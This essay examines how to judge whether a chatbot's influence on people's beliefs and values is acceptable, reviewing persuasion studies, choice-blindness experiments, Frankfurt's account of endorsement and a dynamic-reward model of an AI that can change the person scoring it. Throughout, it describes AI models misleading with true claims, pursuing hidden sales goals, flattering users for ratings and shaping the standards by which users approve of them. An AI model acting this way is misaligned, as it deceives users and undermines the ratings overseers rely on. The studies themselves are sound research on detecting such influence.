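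Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to rate 466,769 claims that AI models made in political conversations, and found that 81% were more accurate than not. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

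The false claims themselves don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of claims a model made predicted how persuasive it was, and having more inaccurate claims among them didn't make it more persuasive. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, so it may have run out of accurate ones.

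A company could therefore make its chatbot less truthful by training it to persuade, even if it never intended the chatbot to lie. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because one training method made models more accurate with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. But we can't tell from the size of a belief shift whether it was towards the truth.

### True claims that leave a false impression

An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points. That figure understates how persuasive the AI could be, because it includes the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the AI didn't argue for the theory and belief fell. When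 it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

The paper uses the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. An AI can do this by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out the context that explains them, or placing two true claims side by side to imply a connection.

Suppose Ruth's chatbot says that a fund made money in seven of the past ten years. This is true, and the fund gained 10% in each of those years. But it lost 30% in each of the other three, so 100 pounds invested at the start would now be worth about 67. Checking the chatbot's statement wouldn't reveal a problem, but if researchers asked Ruth whether the fund had grown over the decade, she would probably say, wrongly, that it had. Researchers who use truth as a proxy should therefore test what people now believe as well as what the AI said, and include questions that the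 AI had a reason to avoid.

An AI can slant a summary without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts in each of 160 scenarios, such as advising someone about a financial product. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as attracting customers. The goal rarely changed which facts the models included. Even for the most affected model, the shift towards favourable facts was about one fact in every ten scenarios. But when given a goal, the models tended to put favourable facts earlier and use more flattering terms, such as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

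No one read these summaries to make a decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wording would have changed anyone's beliefs. If the wording did change them, it would be hard to say whether they moved closer to the truth. Ruth might know every relevant fact about a fund and still give too little weight to the losses because the summary mentioned them last.

### Right for bad reasons, wrong for good ones

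People can also reach a true belief through deception. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI was allowed to invent evidence whichever side it argued for, and 11.8% of its claims *against* conspiracy theories were false. Some people may have moved towards the truth partly because the AI lied to them. If all that matters is whether the resulting belief is true, those changes were as good as any others.

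Ruth might disagree. Suppose the chatbot invents a regulator's report to convince her that most funds survive. Her new belief is true, but only by luck, since the chatbot could just as easily have invented a report to support a false claim. If she discovers that the report is fake, she might sensibly give up the belief until she has checked it. If she then finds real figures that support it, she can return to the belief and still reject how the chatbot convinced her.

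People can keep a true belief after this kind of discovery. Everyone in the fourth experiment had a corrective conversation. Among those whose AI had argued against their theory, the AI's effect on belief remained afterwards. However, the researchers didn't measure whether people approved of how they had reached the belief.

An honest process can also lead to a false belief. A chatbot might show Ruth a fund's audited accounts, explain what auditors can miss, and conclude that the fund is probably sound. If the accounts turn out to be fraudulent, the chatbot has moved her towards a false belief. Ruth would then reject the belief but not the way the chatbot led her to it. Truth is therefore a better guide to her view of the belief than to her view of the process.

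Judging influence by single outcomes is also unfair to advisers who deal with uncertainty. When an adviser correctly says that something is 80% likely, it will still fail to happen one time in five. Researchers could instead score an AI over many questions, or ask whether the person's confidence matched the evidence available at the time. By the second standard, the honest chatbot did well even though its conclusion was wrong.

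### When there is no fact to check

A choice can't be true or false, but researchers can sometimes say that one option is better than another. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to rate four options in each of several invented scenarios, before and after talking to GPT-4o. In one scenario, the user wanted a fitness tracker, and one option met the user's needs and budget. The others were a product that resembled an online scam, one that cost too much, and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

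When the AI had a hidden aim of promoting one of the harmful options, people's top choice moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of the financial cases, compared with 28.3% when the AI was neutral. (These figures include people who switched from one harmful option to another.) Also giving the AI a list of manipulation tactics made no significant difference. Yet 87% of the people whose AI had the hidden aim but no list found it helpful with these decisions. Evaluating the quality of people's choices revealed a problem that most participants' own assessments would not have revealed.

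That standard works for the fitness tracker because the scenario states what the user needs and can afford. For scenarios about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, Sabour and colleagues treated active problem-solving as the best option and emotional venting as harmful, based on research linking ways of coping to anxiety and depression. This may be good advice for most people, but someone who has just argued with a friend might want to vent and be glad they did. The researchers explained the best options to participants at the end. Asking participants whether they agreed would have shown how well the researchers' standard matched their own.

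Truth is an even less useful test when an AI changes people's values. If the chatbot describes the fund completely and accurately, and Ruth comes to care more about growing her money than keeping it safe, researchers can check the facts behind her new preference but not whether the preference itself is true.

Many persuasion experiments study changes like this. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political opinions, so they could check the models' claims but not whether participants ended up with the correct opinion. DeliberationBench instead used the results of deliberative polls as its standard.

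### Who decides what is true?

Even for factual questions, somebody has to decide the right answer. This is easy for the physics questions in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, because anyone can work through the reasoning. It is harder for claims about politics or recent history. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their AI fact-checker with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, and the accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84. This is strong agreement, but all the messages came from one version of GPT-4o. Agreement also can't reveal errors that the AI and the professionals share, for example because they rely on the same sources.

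The conspiracy theories that people named to Costello and colleagues included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether it did, so researchers who counted any fall in this belief as a move towards the truth would be taking a side. They could avoid this by leaving such topics out or reporting them separately, which would not affect the results for theories that are clearly false.

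Sometimes nobody knows yet whether the resulting belief is true. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, talking to an AI about the event reduced people's belief in their conspiracy theory by about 7 points more than talking to it about an unrelated topic.

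Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to be cautious until they knew more. Belief in conspiracies fell, but trust in the official explanation didn't detectably rise, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one. Nobody could yet prove every conspiracy theory false. The best argument that the AI improved people's beliefs is that people had been more confident than the evidence justified. Researchers can assess this before the facts are settled, but people who distrust the authorities may also disagree about how strong the evidence is.

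The people who judge whether a claim is true may have an interest in the answer. If the company behind Ruth's chatbot chose the fact-checker, it could pick one that would approve any claim that helped sell its funds. Researchers should say who judged each claim and publish the evidence. On contested questions, they could recruit fact-checkers with opposing views and allow a verdict of "unsettled". For unsettled claims, they can still report how far people's beliefs moved, but they will need another proxy for whether people would welcome the change.

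## Can people tell what changed their minds?

When researchers can't settle whether a belief is true, they usually ask the person whether they endorse the change. Suppose Ruth says, "I'm glad the chatbot changed my mind, because its figures on long-term returns were so convincing." Her answer assumes that she remembers doubting risky investments, knows her view has changed since, and is right that the figures changed it. People can be wrong about each of these, sometimes within minutes.

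### Remembering the earlier view

Some of the most surprising evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for a different one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, tested 120 people using a card trick:

1. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive.
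2. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table.
3. In three of the 15 rounds, a second card hidden behind the photographs let the experimenter hand over the face that the participant had rejected.
4. The participant picked up the photograph and explained why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when counting those they identified afterwards. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two women looked less alike. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. On average, participants explained swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as real ones.

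People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page, revealing statements with the opposite meaning beside the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

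The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning. Participants corrected 44% of the reversed answers about general principles and 50% of those about current issues, including a few they identified only after hearing about the trick. Most people (69%) missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously against their original view at least once.

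People can also misremember their views without seeing a false record, as the students who discussed busing did. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. They weren't told that its suggestions favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those who got suggestions favouring social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

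At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought before they started writing. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the groups' earlier views should have been about the same on average. Yet the assistant shifted people's recollections of those views by 14% of a standard deviation. Subtracting recalled opinions from current ones would therefore underestimate how much the assistant had changed people's minds.

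### Noticing that a view has changed

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight away, so they couldn't tell whether people would have kept their reversed opinions. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 372 people in total, that tested whether such changes last. Participants used a tablet to rate political statements from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and after about a week.

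The table shows how many of these later ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer. The first figure in each cell comes from the first experiment and the second from the replication.

| What happened to the original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet altered it, and the person accepted this | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| The tablet altered it, and the person corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
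| The tablet left it alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The top row probably overstates the effect. People were less confident about the answers they let the tablet alter, so some of those answers might have drifted anyway. A fairer test compares all the altered answers with the unaltered ones, since the tablet chose at random which to alter. By this test, the alterations shifted people's ratings by 12 to 13 points at first, and the ratings were still shifted by 5 to 7 points after a week. People whose ratings stayed shifted had changed their minds without knowing it.

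Nisbett and Wilson (1977) review similar evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays opposing their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen to do so moved towards the position in their essay. When the researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, whereas a control group remembered its old one accurately.

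Sometimes people's behaviour changes while what they say about themselves stays the same. Valins and Ray had people who feared snakes listen to a recording that they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds meant nothing, yet they didn't report being less afraid. They may have become calmer without noticing, or been just as frightened but more willing to approach.

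Most people who used the slanted writing assistant seemed unaware of its slant. Only 10% of those whose view it supported disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. In the first group, 34% said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, as did about 20% of the second. Many of those who denied its influence may have been right, since it moved average opinion by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

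### Knowing the reason for the change

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their judgments, and instead explain them using general ideas about what tends to cause what. In one of their experiments, which Wu (2026) summarises in *Aligning to Illusions*, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

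On this theory, people's explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Ruth can see that figures on returns might change someone's mind, so she would probably mention them if they had changed hers, but she might also mention them if they hadn't. If she became keener on the fund simply because the chatbot kept repeating the fund's name, she would be less likely to think of that as the reason.

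*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes the evidence for this theory. It argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their data don't support the theory once you account for the cues participants got from the experimental situation. Choice blindness experiments give more direct evidence, because the researcher knows which option each person chose and can compare it with the explanation that person gives.

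Wu used this approach with people who compared answers from an AI, a task developers rely on to train chatbots on human preferences. Fifty people each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of each person's pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps.

One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only in that answer.

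However, most people's justifications didn't show that they had adopted the swapped answer:

| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Something in the answer they originally chose | 34.5% |
| Something in the swapped answer | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9% |

People's reasons fitted their original choice more often than the swapped one. Wu interprets this as a kind of implicit memory, though some people may have written down what they remembered without reading the page closely. Language models sorted most of the reasons, with manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

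Explaining an opinion may also strengthen it. Strandberg and colleagues asked half their participants to read their answers aloud and the other half to give reasons as well. Among people who accepted an altered answer as their own, ratings moved by about 20 points in the first group and 30 in the second. A week later, about 10 and 20 points of the shift remained. But the people who gave reasons also corrected more of the altered answers, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to sway. When the researchers included the corrected answers, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

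### Are people really blind to the swap?

People may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) had 64 people choose between images on a computer and swapped eight of their choices. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and they didn't report all the swaps they had noticed. Wu's results also suggest that some people kept quiet. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Together they were 40% of the participants, far more than the 9% detection rate might suggest.

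Grassi and colleagues conclude that people notice a mismatch but hesitate to report it. This may go too far, because pupils widen with surprise and arousal, which doesn't prove that someone consciously recognised the swap. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps that they didn't report even afterwards. Hall and colleagues had also considered whether people noticed the reversals but kept quiet, and replied that participants who reported nothing seemed surprised and curious when they learned about them. Their participants could also have explained a mismatch as a slip of the pen, as those who corrected their answers often did.

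Silence is also a problem for researchers measuring endorsement, because people who don't point out an error in the record of their choice may not mention that they dislike how a chatbot treated them.

Low stakes could also make the effect look stronger than it is in everyday life. Picking a photograph in a laboratory has no lasting consequences, so Ruth would have more reason to protest if a bank put her savings in the wrong fund. McLaughlin and Somerville extended the method to investments and pensions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, though participants in such experiments aren't necessarily deciding about their own savings.

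People are better at noticing changes to their answers when they hold the opinion strongly. In the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, average confidence was 70 out of 100 for the answers people corrected, and 56 for those they didn't. Hall and colleagues found that people also noticed more reversals when their ratings were extreme, but still missed 31% of reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Ruth's original rating of 37 was mild, so she might be fairly easy to fool. Someone with a lifelong objection to gambling on shares would probably be harder to fool.

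Accepting a false record is also different from approving of an influence. If a tablet shows that Ruth answered 70, she has good reason to believe it, because tablets usually store answers correctly. An article in Scientific American suggests that false feedback works partly because people don't feel criticised, so they have no need to defend themselves. A chatbot that openly disagrees with Ruth might make her defensive. The writing assistant is more like the tablet in this respect, because its arguments appeared in people's own posts.

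Someone who misses a swap may still have given a meaningful answer originally. Ruth's 37 could have been an accurate measure of her opinion that morning, even if she can't recognise it in the afternoon. Choice blindness therefore casts more doubt on people's memories and explanations than on ratings that researchers record at the time.

### Which proxies depend most on self-knowledge?

How much these findings matter for a proxy depends on what the researcher asks.

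| Proxy | What people need to know about themselves | How much the evidence weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment after a debrief | Only their present view, if the question is "Do you believe this now?" Their old view and what changed it, if the question is "Would you have come to believe this anyway?" | Slightly for present belief, severely for what would have happened anyway |
| Delayed re-evaluation | What they used to think, and how the conversation affected them | Severely, unless researchers kept a record |
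| Hypothetical prior consent | How they would respond to the influence | Moderately |
| Informed counterfactual judgment | Nothing, if researchers compare group averages. What changed their minds, if individuals explain their revisions | Hardly at all for averages, considerably for explanations |

Even consent given before any change can rest on a mistake, because people can overestimate how well they would resist. When Johansson and colleagues described the card trick to participants who hadn't noticed any swaps, 84% thought they would have spotted one. Ruth might likewise agree to talk to a chatbot with a sales target because she is wrongly sure she would notice if it tried anything underhand.

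People's explanations for changing their minds can mislead researchers even when the briefing is balanced. If Ruth lowers her rating from 52 to 45 and says that she hadn't known about the fees, she may be citing them only because they are the most obvious reason. To test whether the fees mattered, researchers could give other savers the same briefing without the information about fees and see whether their ratings fall as far.

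### Testing whether people know their own views

Showing people a record of their earlier opinions helps here, as it does in delayed re-evaluation. Researchers should first ask people to guess their earlier rating, which tests memory without deception. If Ruth guesses 50, she doesn't know that she has moved 15 points. The record has to be accurate, because many people will accept a wrong one. Researchers should ask for explanations last, in case giving reasons strengthens the new view.

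As a further check, a researcher could follow the questions about endorsement by showing people several of their earlier answers, with one or two altered, and asking whether each looks right. A visible "change" button, like the one Strandberg and colleagues used, would make it easier to object. If people who missed the altered answers approved of the chatbot's influence far more often than people who caught them, the overall approval rate would deserve less trust. But catching altered answers also depends on confidence, so researchers would need to compare people who had been about equally sure of their original answers.

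The ratings a week later show that this check can change people's opinions. Researchers should therefore alter answers on subjects unrelated to the chatbot's advice, restore the real answers before people leave, and warn them that a false impression can linger. They should also make the alterations at the end, because people who notice one become suspicious of everything that follows.

A bolder version would test approval directly by showing a random half of participants their real change and telling the other half that they had moved the same distance in the opposite direction. In the second group, Ruth might read that the chatbot had moved her from 52 down to 37, making her more cautious. If both groups were equally glad of the change and equally ready to explain why it was an improvement, their approval would be very weak evidence that they endorsed the chatbot's actual effect on them.

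## What if the AI also shaped the judgment that approves?

People can remember a change perfectly and still judge it by standards the AI gave them. In one version of Ruth's case, the chatbot steers her for months until she cares mainly about returns and no longer minds being steered. She would catch every altered answer and describe her old views correctly. Her approval is sincere, but the chatbot helped produce it.

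To state the problem precisely, let $\theta_0$ stand for a person's preferences, beliefs and standards before an influence $x$, and $\theta_x$ for the same things afterwards. Let $A(x;\theta)$ be the verdict the person would give on $x$ if they judged by $\theta$. If researchers rely on approval after the event, they accept the influence whenever

$$A(x;\theta_x) = \text{approve}$$

Ruth judges the AI's influence by standards that the influence helped shape. An AI can therefore pass this test either by treating people in ways they would have approved of all along or by changing them until they approve, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

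This kind of circularity isn't always a bad sign. Someone who takes a statistics course may later value it partly because it taught them to care about sound reasoning, and few people would dismiss their approval for that reason. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot influenced Ruth the way a good teacher would.

### Does approval need further approval?

Ruth wants the risky fund and approves of wanting it. A researcher could also ask whether she approves of being someone who approves of that desire. But if the chatbot could shape her first approval, it could shape this one too, and the same problem would arise for every further approval the researcher asked about.

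Frankfurt's account faces the same regress. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is just another desire, so it adds to a person's inner conflicts without settling them. People might not care which of their second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which first-order desire wins. Frankfurt had already argued that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires. Watson thought this was arbitrary if it only meant refusing to go any higher. And if commitment is what matters, the levels of desire seem unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

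Frankfurt responded with an analogy, which *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) explains. Someone who has done a calculation could check it any number of times, but stopping isn't arbitrary once they are sure that further accurate checks would give the same answer. Similarly, people can stop questioning a desire once they are wholehearted about it, with no conflict or doubt left to resolve. Frankfurt later dropped the idea that being wholehearted takes a decision. *The Faintest Passion* (1992) says that people are wholehearted when they are satisfied with their desires, meaning that they have no interest in changing them. This satisfaction has to come from understanding and evaluating their own condition, but it doesn't require a further desire, so the regress stops.

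Rostbøll doubts that people can evaluate their condition without taking a stance on it. If they take no stance, their satisfaction is just something that has happened to them, and they look much like wantons. Rostbøll concludes that we also need to know how they came to be satisfied. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, raises a different worry about siding with a desire. A student jealous of a classmate's grade might side with his wish to congratulate the classmate because he wants to seem like a good person, but he is still jealous. Ruth might likewise say she is glad to be bolder with money because she likes seeing herself that way.

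Even if Frankfurt's reply stops the regress, it doesn't help a researcher detect an AI's effect on approval. Thorough manipulation would leave Ruth with no conflict or doubt, so she would be wholehearted. However many times she rechecked her approval, she would use the same manipulated judgment and reach the same answer.

Watson's own account, which relies on people's values instead of levels of desire, suggests a more practical approach. He argued that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they still hold. If the chatbot has changed Ruth's attitude to risk but not her views on honesty or her duties to her family, she can use those views to judge what it did. She has fewer values left to judge it by if it has changed more of them.

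### A model of an AI that can change the person it serves

Carroll and colleagues turned the problem into a mathematical model. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI acts step by step and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function, which scores each step, normally stays fixed. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, the scores come from a person whom the AI can change. The model has five parts:

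- $S$ is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI.
- $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that the person would give that step if they were in cognitive state $\theta$.

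Each version of a person can score the same action differently, so designers have to decide whose scores to add up. In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | 10 | −100 |
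| **Believing Bob** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI acts three times. The next table compares the total scores for doing nothing every time and for showing him conspiracy theories every time.

| Whose judgment counts | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
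| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Show them |
| Both versions, who must agree | 30 from natural Bob, −300 from believing Bob | −300 from natural Bob, 300 from believing Bob | Nothing |

**Judging by final preferences** rewards the AI for influencing Bob. Looking back, Bob gives a total of 30 if the AI has left him alone and 300 if it has converted him. Each course of action gets its score from the person it produces, which is the circle described above. Even if the AI acts only once, influencing Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, because people rate a response after reading it. Without special precautions, a chatbot might learn to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

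**Judging by current preferences** penalizes the AI for converting Bob, because natural Bob gives the first step −100. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher (20 against 0), but over three steps, converting him does. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for models with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always change them.

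Making the AI plan less far ahead is at best a partial solution. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

**Judging by initial preferences** protects Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired. If only her initial preferences count, the trainer must never nudge her. The same rule would forbid any personal growth that people don't already want.

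Serving people's initial preferences can also trap them. If Bob starts as a believer, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him in that life, even though he rates every further step −10.

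**Requiring agreement** means that the AI may act only if no version of the person would prefer that it do nothing. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes the exercise. Doing nothing always passes, and in both examples it is the only option that does. The rule is less restrictive when a person's different selves disagree less. If tired Diana rated a nudge 20 instead of −100, both versions of her would prefer it to being left alone, and the trainer could nudge her.

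Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana to exercise. No rule based only on the numbers can do both, because the numbers are the same in both cases. One could object that nudging Diana is paternalistic, or that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that designers could find and measure everything relevant. Checking whether Bob's new beliefs are true might settle his case, but not one in which only a person's values have changed.

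Even if the designers treated the person's cognitive state as another part of the world, they would still have to decide which version of the person scores a step that changes that person.

The model also leaves out part of what endorsement means. In it, people score the AI's actions but can't directly score the change from one cognitive state to another. Ruth might like every piece of advice she received and still object to having become someone who likes such advice. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward function evaluate such changes directly, which would bring the model closer to Frankfurt's idea of attitudes towards one's own desires.

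### How experiments can become circular

A debrief can also persuade people, so an experiment can keep shaping their judgment after the original influence has ended. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, the corrective debrief pushed belief in conspiracy theories below its starting level. If participants had then said whether they were glad about the first conversation, they would have been judging it by standards and beliefs that the debrief had helped to form. Researchers can test several debriefs on different people, but any explanation of the original influence will have some influence too.

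The AI that explains an influence may also have exerted it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which reports the same debrief, describes the correcting AI as another instance of the model that had misled participants. Smith and colleagues took the labels in their live warnings from the manipulative chatbot's own plans. These arrangements made sense in these experiments because the researchers controlled the instructions and wanted the influence exposed.

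They would be much riskier in a product. If Ruth asks the company's chatbot why it recommended the fund, it might say that the fund suits her long-term goals and leave out the sales target. It could do this even if nobody told it to, because training on customers' ratings could have taught it to give explanations that people like. A fresh copy of the same model would have no earlier answers to defend, but it would probably have the same habits and blind spots.

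A chatbot might also change what people count as manipulation. Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights that pick out some cases and leave others in the dark. If Ruth comes to think manipulation has to be hidden, she won't object to a chatbot that openly shames her for being timid. If she thinks it has to involve a lie, she will accept accurate statistics that someone has selected to mislead her. A chatbot could teach her either definition while answering an innocent question about advertising. No experiment seems to have tested whether chatbots shift people's definitions this way.

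Researchers could test whether a chatbot has changed the standard people judge it by, using fixed examples that survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. Before and after several weeks with a chatbot, participants would rate how manipulative other chatbots were in the same five short conversations with other people. Suppose Ruth's average rating falls from 5.5 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Since the examples are the same, her standard has probably changed. If she then gives her own chatbot a 4, that might correspond to a 5 by her old standard. A control group would show how far ratings fall just because people have seen the examples before. But even a clear effect wouldn't show which standard was better, since Ruth might have learned that her old one was too suspicious.

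### Can researchers break the circle?

Researchers can record people's judgments before the AI has a chance to affect them. Specific standards are more useful here than the general verdicts requested in studies of hypothetical prior consent. Ruth could write down that she would object to a false deadline or an undisclosed sales target, but wouldn't mind blunt criticism. After the conversation, she or somebody else could compare the transcript with her list. The chatbot might still change how she interprets the list, so it should contain concrete examples instead of words such as "pressure".

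Like the initial preferences in the model, these records don't account for anything Ruth has since learned. If she says she no longer minds blunt criticism of her spending, she may have grown used to bad treatment or discovered that the criticism helps her. Someone who has used chatbots every day for years also can't supply standards that predate that use. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically asking people for their current preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because people whom an AI has already changed may ask it to continue.

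Comparing people who used the AI with people who didn't avoids relying on anyone's old opinions. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as a difference between how a person's reward function develops with the AI and how it would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Researchers could randomly assign people to use Ruth's chatbot or not, then show everyone the same full account of what it does and ask whether they approve.

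Suppose 70% of the users approve, compared with 40% of the non-users. The chatbot has then raised approval of itself by 30 percentage points, but perhaps partly by teaching people useful facts about investing. A third group could learn the same facts from a neutral source. If 55% of that group approved, the facts could account for about half of the gap. The other 15 points might reflect captured judgment, or something people can learn only by using the chatbot, such as how patient it is with beginners.

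This comparison depends on what the non-users do instead. If they get their financial advice from adverts or from another company's chatbot, their judgment isn't a neutral standard. Carroll and colleagues considered an AI that judges its actions by the preferences people would have developed without it, and found that such an AI would not help people improve on those preferences. Like other group comparisons, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot created Ruth's own approval.

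Independent evaluators could replace the AI wherever it would otherwise judge or explain itself. People with no stake in the company could write the debrief, and a model from another developer could check the transcript for tactics and false claims. That model may not be fully independent, though, because the two developers may train on similar text and human ratings, and both models might then overlook the same kind of flattery. Researchers could test for this by planting known tactics in some transcripts and counting how often both models miss the same ones.

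Independent evaluators can still be wrong. Carroll and colleagues discuss choosing one privileged set of preferences, such as those a person would have without cognitive biases, and judging everything by it. This works if someone chooses the right set, but that choice requires a moral judgment that the model can't supply. If a panel decides that Ruth's cautious self is the real one, it takes a side in the dispute it was supposed to settle.

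The remaining proposal is to keep endorsement scores out of training. If a developer rewards a chatbot whenever people approve of its influence after a debrief, training will reinforce anything that raises approval, including changes to people's standards. If the developer uses the score only as a check, the chatbot gets no direct reward for changing those standards. Hewitt and colleagues gave developers similar advice about deliberative polls.

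Keeping endorsement scores out of training doesn't stop a chatbot from changing people's judgment for other reasons. One trained to keep people talking might make them fonder of it, which would raise its scores. The scores can also affect development without entering the training data. If a company builds 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest score, it has selected for approval as training would, though less intensively. To limit this, an outside body could run the survey and tell the company only whether a version had passed. But if the company could resubmit without limit, it would eventually find a version that passed, whether or not people had good reason to approve of it.

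## Do the measures agree, and what should be done when they conflict?

A company might eventually find a chatbot that passes one endorsement survey, but finding one that passes several different tests would be harder. If Ruth approves after the debrief, still approves a year later and would have agreed beforehand, the same mistake is less likely to explain all three answers. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of the same thing "convergent validity".

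### Why the methods have to differ

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out the classic way to test whether different measures agree. It distinguishes validity from reliability, which is agreement between two very similar attempts to measure the same thing. Asking Ruth twice in ten minutes whether she approves tests reliability. Comparing her answer with standards she wrote before the conversation comes closer to testing validity.

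Measures can also agree just because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske give an example from 1934, in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with test scores for courtesy. The children probably had a good or bad overall opinion of each classmate, which affected every rating they gave.

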